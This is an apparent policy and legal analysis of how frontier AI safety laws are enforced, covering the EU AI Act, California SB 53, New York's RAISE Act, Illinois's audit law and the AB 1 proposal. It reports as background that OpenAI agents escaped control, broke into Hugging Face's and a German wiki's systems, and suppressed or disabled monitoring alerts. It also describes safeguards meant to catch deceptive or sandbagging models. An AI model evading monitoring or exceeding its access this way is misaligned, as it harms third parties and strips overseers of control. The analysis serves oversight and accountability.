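Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission may begin with an informal "structured dialogue". If it makes a formal request, Article 101 allows it to fine the developer for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This provision seems to apply only to answers to requests, so it may not cover a false statement in a Model Report that a company filed under the code. The Commission could address this by formally requesting the same information from the company.

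Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, to investigate systemic risks or to judge compliance when the information it has gathered is not enough. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. If a company reported that its model gave novices no useful help with a biological weapon, for example, those experts could repeat the test and compare the results. Neither California nor New York gives any official a comparable power.

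The Commission can draw those experts from its Scientific Panel. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the panel has 60 independent members and had recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. The panel can also issue a "qualified alert" about a model, which can start an investigation. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. These appointments partly address the code chairs' concern that the office lacked expertise, although part-time advisers cannot review every filing.

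If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses such a request can be fined. The developer can instead offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding.

The Commission can fine a company under Article 101 of the EU AI Act only for an intentional or negligent breach. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Breaking the code of practice is not itself a ground for a fine, so the Commission would have to show that a signatory had breached the Act. It must, however, take commitments made under the code into account when it sets the amount.

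Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a case about missing documents would be weak for now if it concerned an older model such as Grok-3.

By October 2026 the AI Office had reached the first of these stages, sending requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. No fine or model evaluation appears to have become public by early December. Four months is a short time for a procedure with hearings and court review, so the lack of fines is weak evidence about how strict the Commission will be.

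### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

Even so, some of the allegations resemble breaches of SB 53, which bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company did not follow its own internal policies.

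The older laws give the state two advantages. First, they offer a wider choice of remedies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, whereas SB 53 provides only for a penalty of at most $1 million per violation. Second, the state does not have to link each statement to a catastrophic risk, which would be hard for an attack that is not known to have hurt anyone.

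This also means the case may do little to settle what SB 53 requires. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, so the state could still invoke SB 53. But a court could decide the whole case on ordinary rules about deception and nuisance.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told Boone that since the attack, OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. Those steps came after July, while the complaint is mainly about what the company knew and told the public before then.

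The dispute also shows how hard it is for a state to get information after an incident. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all of the incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

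Even if the figure is right, SB 53 would probably have required few reports, because it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The state would be unable to tell which incidents qualified without the details it says OpenAI withheld.

The order of events is in dispute. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, its own monitoring raised an alert and the company then contacted Hugging Face. Logs and internal messages could show which version is correct.

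Other states have also turned to general laws. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, a group of attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. A state can bring such a case without a frontier AI law, but it then has no published framework to compare with the company's conduct.

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

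There is little public evidence about compliance in SB 53's first year. METR's survey of twelve frameworks predates the law and examined what companies had written rather than what they did. The Midas Project has made two sets of allegations against OpenAI, which show how difficult it can be to determine whether even a single company has complied.

The earlier allegations concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. It was the first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. For some models at that level, the framework requires misalignment safeguards, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards.

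OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company admitted that its wording was "ambiguous" but argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026: *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It had explained this in the system card published with the model. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

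Critics challenged both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework ambiguous and argued that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before release. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it could not easily prove that the model lacked this capability.

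The dispute over wording matters more legally than the dispute over autonomy. If a company can decide on release day what an unclear promise means, it can loosen the promise without formally changing it. SB 53's 30-day rule covers material modifications to a framework but not new interpretations of it. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks, and a judge might hesitate to penalize a company for breaking an unclear rule.

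OpenAI could have avoided the problem by amending its framework first, because the law lets companies weaken their commitments openly. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" for that reason. He said the law requires a company, at minimum, to adopt a safety plan of its choice, describe it honestly and not violate it.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state laws, including those on AI safety, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. After the July attack, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards for models it used internally on a large scale.

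### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, three months after the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework. The framework commits the company to assessing new models for four kinds of risk and assigning risk tiers, each with its own safeguards. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released three models without publishing their risk tiers: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

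Forlini reported that the system cards for these models did not mention the tiers and had no sections matching the four kinds of risk. The article describes tiers for all four, but the framework sets them only for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, not for harmful manipulation.

OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had evaluated the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said its newer governance framework explains how its practices meet specific legal requirements. On this account, the tests OpenAI had already run are the assessments that the governance framework promises, though the two documents use different names for them.

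That defence is fairly strong for cyberattacks. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the definition of that level closely matches the third tier in the governance framework, so a reader who knew both documents could work out the tier. The defence is much weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk. Outsiders also most wanted to see a result for loss of control, because OpenAI agents had broken into another company's systems two months earlier.

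The legal question depends on what OpenAI did internally. If it never assessed the models for loss of control, it would appear to have broken its own framework. If it assessed them but left out the results, the required summaries in its transparency reports would appear incomplete. OpenAI could answer that a summary does not have to state a tier, or that its system cards covered the same risks under other headings. In the framework, OpenAI promises only to publish "details" of the assessments.

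If a court accepted all the allegations and counted each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. If it also counted each of the three kinds of risk separately, and treated the breach of the framework and the incomplete report as different violations, the maximum would be $18 million for 18 violations. In New York, three similar releases after 1 January 2027 could bring penalties of up to $7 million if the court counted one violation for each.

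As of early December, California Attorney General Bonta did not appear to have responded publicly to the September allegations or brought a case under SB 53. His office said in September that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws, so it may be examining the complaint privately.

The AI Office is better placed than anyone in California to resolve this dispute, because OpenAI's Model Reports should contain the full evaluation results. The Office could therefore check whether OpenAI had assigned the tiers, but it must keep the answer confidential.

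### What employees can report in California

The Midas Project could discover a missing tier by reading public documents, but discovering that a published result is false is much harder. If a company reported that its model had failed a biology test when the model had passed, the people who ran the test would be the most likely to know.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers of any size from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports certain problems, or from using a contract to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities create a catastrophic risk that puts the public's health or safety in specific and substantial danger. The act protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but it does not list journalists. Employees can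 also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline.

Employees who sue over retaliation have strong legal remedies. They have to show only that their report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A judge can order a temporary halt to the retaliation and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order, and the company may have to pay the employee's legal fees.

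Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made a report every month and share reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director accused in a report. The channel could alert the board to a problem before a release, but the company investigates its own conduct.

The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone on an evaluation team would qualify, but an engineer who trained the model and saw a colleague delete bad test results might not. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) attributed the narrow eligibility to late amendments, which also weakened safeguards that critics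 had wanted.

"Illusion" is too strong a word, however, because section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protects employees in general when they report suspected violations of the law, and SB 53 leaves that protection in place. Breaking a framework or lying about catastrophic risk is illegal, so the engineer who reported the deleted results could argue that the report concerned a violation of the law.

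Some employees may lack whistleblower protection when they report a danger that involves no violation of the law. Suppose a company's framework allows it to release a model that helps people make a known pathogen, and the company follows the framework and describes the risk honestly. A covered employee who warned the Attorney General would be protected if the danger was specific and substantial. An engineer who is not a covered employee probably would not be, because there would be no violation to report. SB 53 does not protect contractors who report either dangers or violations.

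The public will learn little about how often employees use these rules, because employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Attorney General's yearly report on them, which begins on 1 January 2027, may contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

### Reporting in New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects employees who report a suspected violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers former employees and many individual contractors. An outside tester in New York may therefore have better protection than one in California, even though SB 53 mentions whistleblowers.

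In the EU, the AI Office runs a secure online tool through which people who work with developers can report possible violations of the AI Act. Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model have a separate channel. They see how the model behaves in everyday use and might notice that it lacks a safeguard its developer described. The European Commission promises to treat information from both channels confidentially.

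The AI Act also extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and lets them go directly to an authority. It is unclear how far it protects the many people who test frontier models in California for American companies. An engineer in San Francisco could send evidence to EU authorities, but would probably have to rely on American law if the company fired them for it. SB 53 protects reports to "a federal authority", which presumably means an American one.

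### What outside readers can check

Outside readers can check whether a document exists, whether it covers the topics the law requires and whether it matches the company's other statements. Both Midas Project complaints rely on comparing OpenAI's published rules with its system cards for particular models.

These comparisons work best when a company writes clear rules. If a company promises to assign one of three tiers, an omission is obvious. The Midas Project would have had nothing to check if the company had only promised to consider risks "as appropriate". Companies that write vague frameworks are therefore less likely to face a complaint, even if they test their models less carefully.

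Readers can also compare a company's statements over time. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint cites a disclosure by OpenAI in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Readers can check that against the company's earlier assurances about oversight, but only because OpenAI revealed the problem. A company that expects each admission to appear in a lawsuit has a reason to reveal less. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces that incentive only for claims brought under SB 53.

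An authority needs the underlying records or access to the model to establish that a published test result is false. The Commission can demand both. California's Attorney General can subpoena records, but a company may dispute how much it has to hand over, as the suit against OpenAI shows. Ziosi and colleagues concluded in a Carnegie report that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined Cal OES. His move gives the agency some of the expertise it would need to question a developer's summary, but not a specific power to demand the test behind it.

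## Audits return: Illinois's law and the proposals of late 2026

Illinois will be the first state to make large frontier developers hire an outsider to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and the yearly audits begin in 2028. California and New York legislators had dropped similar clauses the year before. The Illinois bill passed 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to TechSpective (2026).

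### The auditor's independence and access

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines frontier models and large frontier developers much as California does. Each large developer must hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance", starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The duty to publish a framework in Illinois starts on the same day, so an auditor hired that January would have little conduct under the framework to examine. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

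The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The ban on financial interests clearly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It is less clear whether the ban excludes a firm that also sells the developer security advice, because the act does not define "financial interest".

The act also lets a developer replace its auditor after a critical report, which matters more in a small market. If only 5 to 10 companies need these audits, an auditor might have four clients paying equal fees, and losing one would cut its audit income by a quarter.

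Auditors may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. Test logs and records of release decisions should qualify, since nobody could check compliance without them. The act does not mention access to the model itself, and a developer could argue that a compliance audit does not need it. The developer may also require auditors to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Those limits are understandable because the secrets are valuable, but an auditor without notes would struggle to defend a disputed finding.

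### What the auditor reports and who can read it

The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements where applicable. It must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out their duties. The auditor must also describe the audit method, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

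Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, but the act gives them no right to the full report. SB 1047 and New York's original bill would have let the Attorney General see the full report on request. In Illinois, only the developer and its auditor may ever see the full text unless the state investigates.

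Breaking the framework or failing to commission an audit is a violation, but a critical report is not itself one. The maximum penalty is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue.

The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, so an auditor who found an unreported critical safety incident could probably raise it only as a departure from the incident procedures in the developer's own framework.

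### Compliance and safety

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the new requirement "independent verification". The auditor verifies procedure. Akerman, a law firm, compares the act to federal securities law because the act requires disclosure without letting the state decide which models are good or bad.

Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 80 on a virology test, and a new model scores 78. The auditor can confirm that staff ran the test, that the model scored 78 and that the right committee approved the release. But if the testers made little effort to draw out the model's abilities, it might be capable of scoring 90. The company would still have complied with its framework, unless the framework promised a more thorough test. Another company could fail its audit for skipping a promised test on a harmless model.

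Even so, the audit covers misleading statements, so an auditor can compare a published test result with the original logs and could catch misstatements that outside readers cannot. An auditor could also have helped settle the Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers by looking for internal records of an assessment for loss of control.

The earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would have been harder for an auditor to judge, because it was about the meaning of an ambiguous promise. A July 2025 clause that California later abandoned would have required auditors to report any part of a framework that was too unclear to check. Illinois has no such requirement, so an auditor could accept the developer's reading and find substantial compliance.

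### One audit for documents used in three states

DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the Illinois, California and New York laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audit requirement. Illinois copies California's requirement to describe how the developer "approaches" the same ten topics. A company can therefore publish one framework for all three states if it is detailed enough for New York.

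If it does, the Illinois auditor will be checking the document that also binds the company in California and New York. Suppose Developer A, the hypothetical company with $2 billion in revenue, promises that a safety committee will approve every release, and an auditor finds that one model was released without approval. The attorneys general of all three states could read the finding on A's website. Each could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, but would have to bring a separate case and prove the violation.

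The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the three laws as "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set", with Illinois adding the audit. But an Illinois auditor has no duty to check whether a framework meets New York's "in detail" standard or whether California received its internal-use summaries on time. A company could write a narrower framework for Illinois, although readers would notice the difference. And if the developer redacted an important finding, officials elsewhere would know only that something was missing.

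The audit does not cover the EU's Model Reports. But the European Commission can demand information it needs to assess compliance with the AI Act, so it could ask a developer for the unredacted Illinois report.

### OpenAI's request and the Carnegie recommendations

On 21 August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin reported that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

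OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover the agents' two-month takeover of a German wiki unless the takeover put confidential information at risk. It also would not cover a model that broke only into OpenAI's own systems, as the agents had begun to do before July. The developer would do the monitoring, and the reported request did not include an outside check on it.

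The Carnegie Endowment's November report is mainly about carrying out the existing law. Ziosi and colleagues identify three early choices for California: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. They also want stronger evaluation and fuller incident reporting, and they want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities improve very rapidly.

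Under the report's "trust but verify" approach, government bodies would do the checking. Cal OES can hire experts and improve how it sorts reports without a new law, but it would probably need one to compel developers to hand over test records. The warning about automated research makes the lack of that power more serious, because a company would do such research internally, and the public documents reveal least about internal use of models.

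### The ASSURE Act

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a much stronger proposal, AB 1, on 7 December 2026. Two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, co-sponsored it. The bill would amend SB 53, and the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) sets out its main changes:

| Subject | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
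|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | The developer reports how far third parties were involved | Evaluators assigned by the state work inside large developers |
| Risk assessment before internal use | Only as the developer's framework provides | Required |
| Reportable incidents | Mostly those that cause injury or catastrophe | Also the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 24 hours |
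| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Emergency orders | None | Cal OES may order a developer to contain an incident or disclose information |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |

The biggest change is that California would assign a company's evaluators instead of letting it pick its own auditor, as Illinois does. This would prevent developers from choosing lenient evaluators. The evaluators' value would depend on their access and on Cal OES's ability to select and supervise them.

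AB 1 would also close a gap in the internal-use summaries. A developer that has made no assessment may currently have nothing to summarise. The bill would require it to assess the model before its own staff used it, though that duty alone would not limit how much risk a company may take.

Developer B, the hypothetical startup with $100 million in revenue, could count as large under the new spending test. Its training run would cost about $286 million, and B would meet the test if it spent more than $100 million of that in one year.

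### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies have already given outsiders access voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

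OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models and each work within an agreed scope. The table compares these arrangements with the Illinois audit.

| | Illinois audit | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | State law, from 2028 | Voluntary | Voluntary |
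| Access | Materials reasonably necessary to check compliance | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Publication | The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Developer's redactions | For trade secrets, security, public safety or legal reasons, with an explanation where possible | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |

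An embedded assessor can notice a problem while staff are still deciding how to respond, whereas a yearly auditor may arrive months later. An outside assessor with broad access might have connected the unauthorised message board that one OpenAI team noticed in May 2026 with the outage that agents caused in July, but one whose agreement covered only a single model's test results probably would not have.

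The Illinois audit has the advantage of a fixed list of questions, so a developer and its auditor cannot agree to leave out internal controls or material deviations. The developer also cannot cancel the audit if their relationship deteriorates. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to continue their arrangements, and competitors can decline to copy them. Illinois also requires developers to explain their redactions, although its broad exception for trade secrets could permit more redaction than Anthropic's promise of narrow redactions does.

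An organisation already working inside a company could save time by also doing the Illinois audit, provided neither had a financial interest in the other. But it might have to criticise safeguards it had helped design.

### Cost, auditors and conflicting rules

*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, lists three trade groups that opposed the Illinois bill: NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress. They called the audit premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) similarly argued in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that does not exist.

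In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to act like financial accounting firms, but those firms can compare a company's books with detailed accounting rules. The Illinois act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which cover how to gather evidence and avoid conflicts of interest, but not how to tell whether a test of a model's hacking ability was adequate.

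That gap would be a serious flaw if auditors had to certify that models were safe. The act does not require this, though TechSpective reported industry concerns about private auditors making "subjective safety determinations". Auditors will still have to interpret vague promises. For example, OpenAI's framework rules out a release while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". An auditor could check that the right people decided whether the risk was acceptable and recorded their reasons, without judging whether the decision was correct.

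The shortage of auditors should also ease before 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* noted that there was roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Illinois needs only a few capable teams, because there are perhaps 5 to 10 companies to audit. METR has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI, though, which suggests that companies are drawing on a small pool of auditors.

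California has started to regulate AI auditors. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The provisions StateScoop describes apply to auditors and do not oblige a frontier developer to hire one, although StateScoop calls them "audit requirements". The laws could still help a company in Illinois find a credible auditor.

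Cost is a weaker objection, as it was in California. A $5 million audit would cost any company the law covers less than 1% of its annual revenue. Staff would also have to spend time answering questions and collecting records. That burden would grow if several states demanded separate audits of the same framework, so other states have good reason to accept the Illinois report.

A related complaint is that state rules conflict. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe an "emerging patchwork" in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Dearie goes further in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*, calling the complexity of uncoordinated state rules "inherently dangerous". Dearie leads the Center for American Entrepreneurship, whose corporate advisers include Meta and Amazon.

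So far the frontier AI laws are a poor example of that danger. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template for all three states. California allows 15 days for most incident reports, while Illinois and New York allow 72 hours. Illinois requires a disclosure statement every year and New York every two years. A company can handle these differences by following the strictest rule. AB 1 would strengthen the objection, because its spending test could subject a company to the full duties in California and only the lighter ones elsewhere.

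Support for disclosure extends beyond advocates of heavy regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. That reasoning counts against a law that fixes particular tests or safeguards, but much less against the Illinois audit, which checks rules that developers write themselves and can update.

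SB 53 leaves open how anyone would discover that a company had ignored its rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without strong third-party verification, California might enforce the law only against fairly egregious violations. The Midas Project's unresolved complaints against OpenAI support part of that warning.

### Federal law and the state duties

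If Congress adopted SB 53 as a national standard and barred states from going further, developers would still have to publish frameworks and transparency reports, but the Illinois audit requirement would end. A broader ban on state rules could remove the American disclosure duties altogether. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 cannot remove them by itself, because state laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

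In its August request, OpenAI supported "reverse federalism", according to *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). Under this approach, states would adopt compatible protections that could later become the basis for federal law. Illinois's law fits that plan better than AB 1 because it adds an audit without changing which companies count as large.

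As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the publication Transformer. The Illinois audit would therefore survive all three. They differ in who would check developers:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model.
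- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.

An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act relied on private auditors. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* noted that this draft and the draft Great American AI Act both included independent verification organisations, the kind of body that California's SB 813 now provides for.

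Illinois lets developers comply with its act by following a designated federal law, but only if that law requires independent third-party audits at least as strict as the state's own. The federal audits must cover incident reporting as well as catastrophic risk, although the Illinois audit does not directly cover incident reporting. A federal law that used private verification organisations could meet this condition, but one that relied entirely on federal officials might not, even if the officials had much better access to the models.
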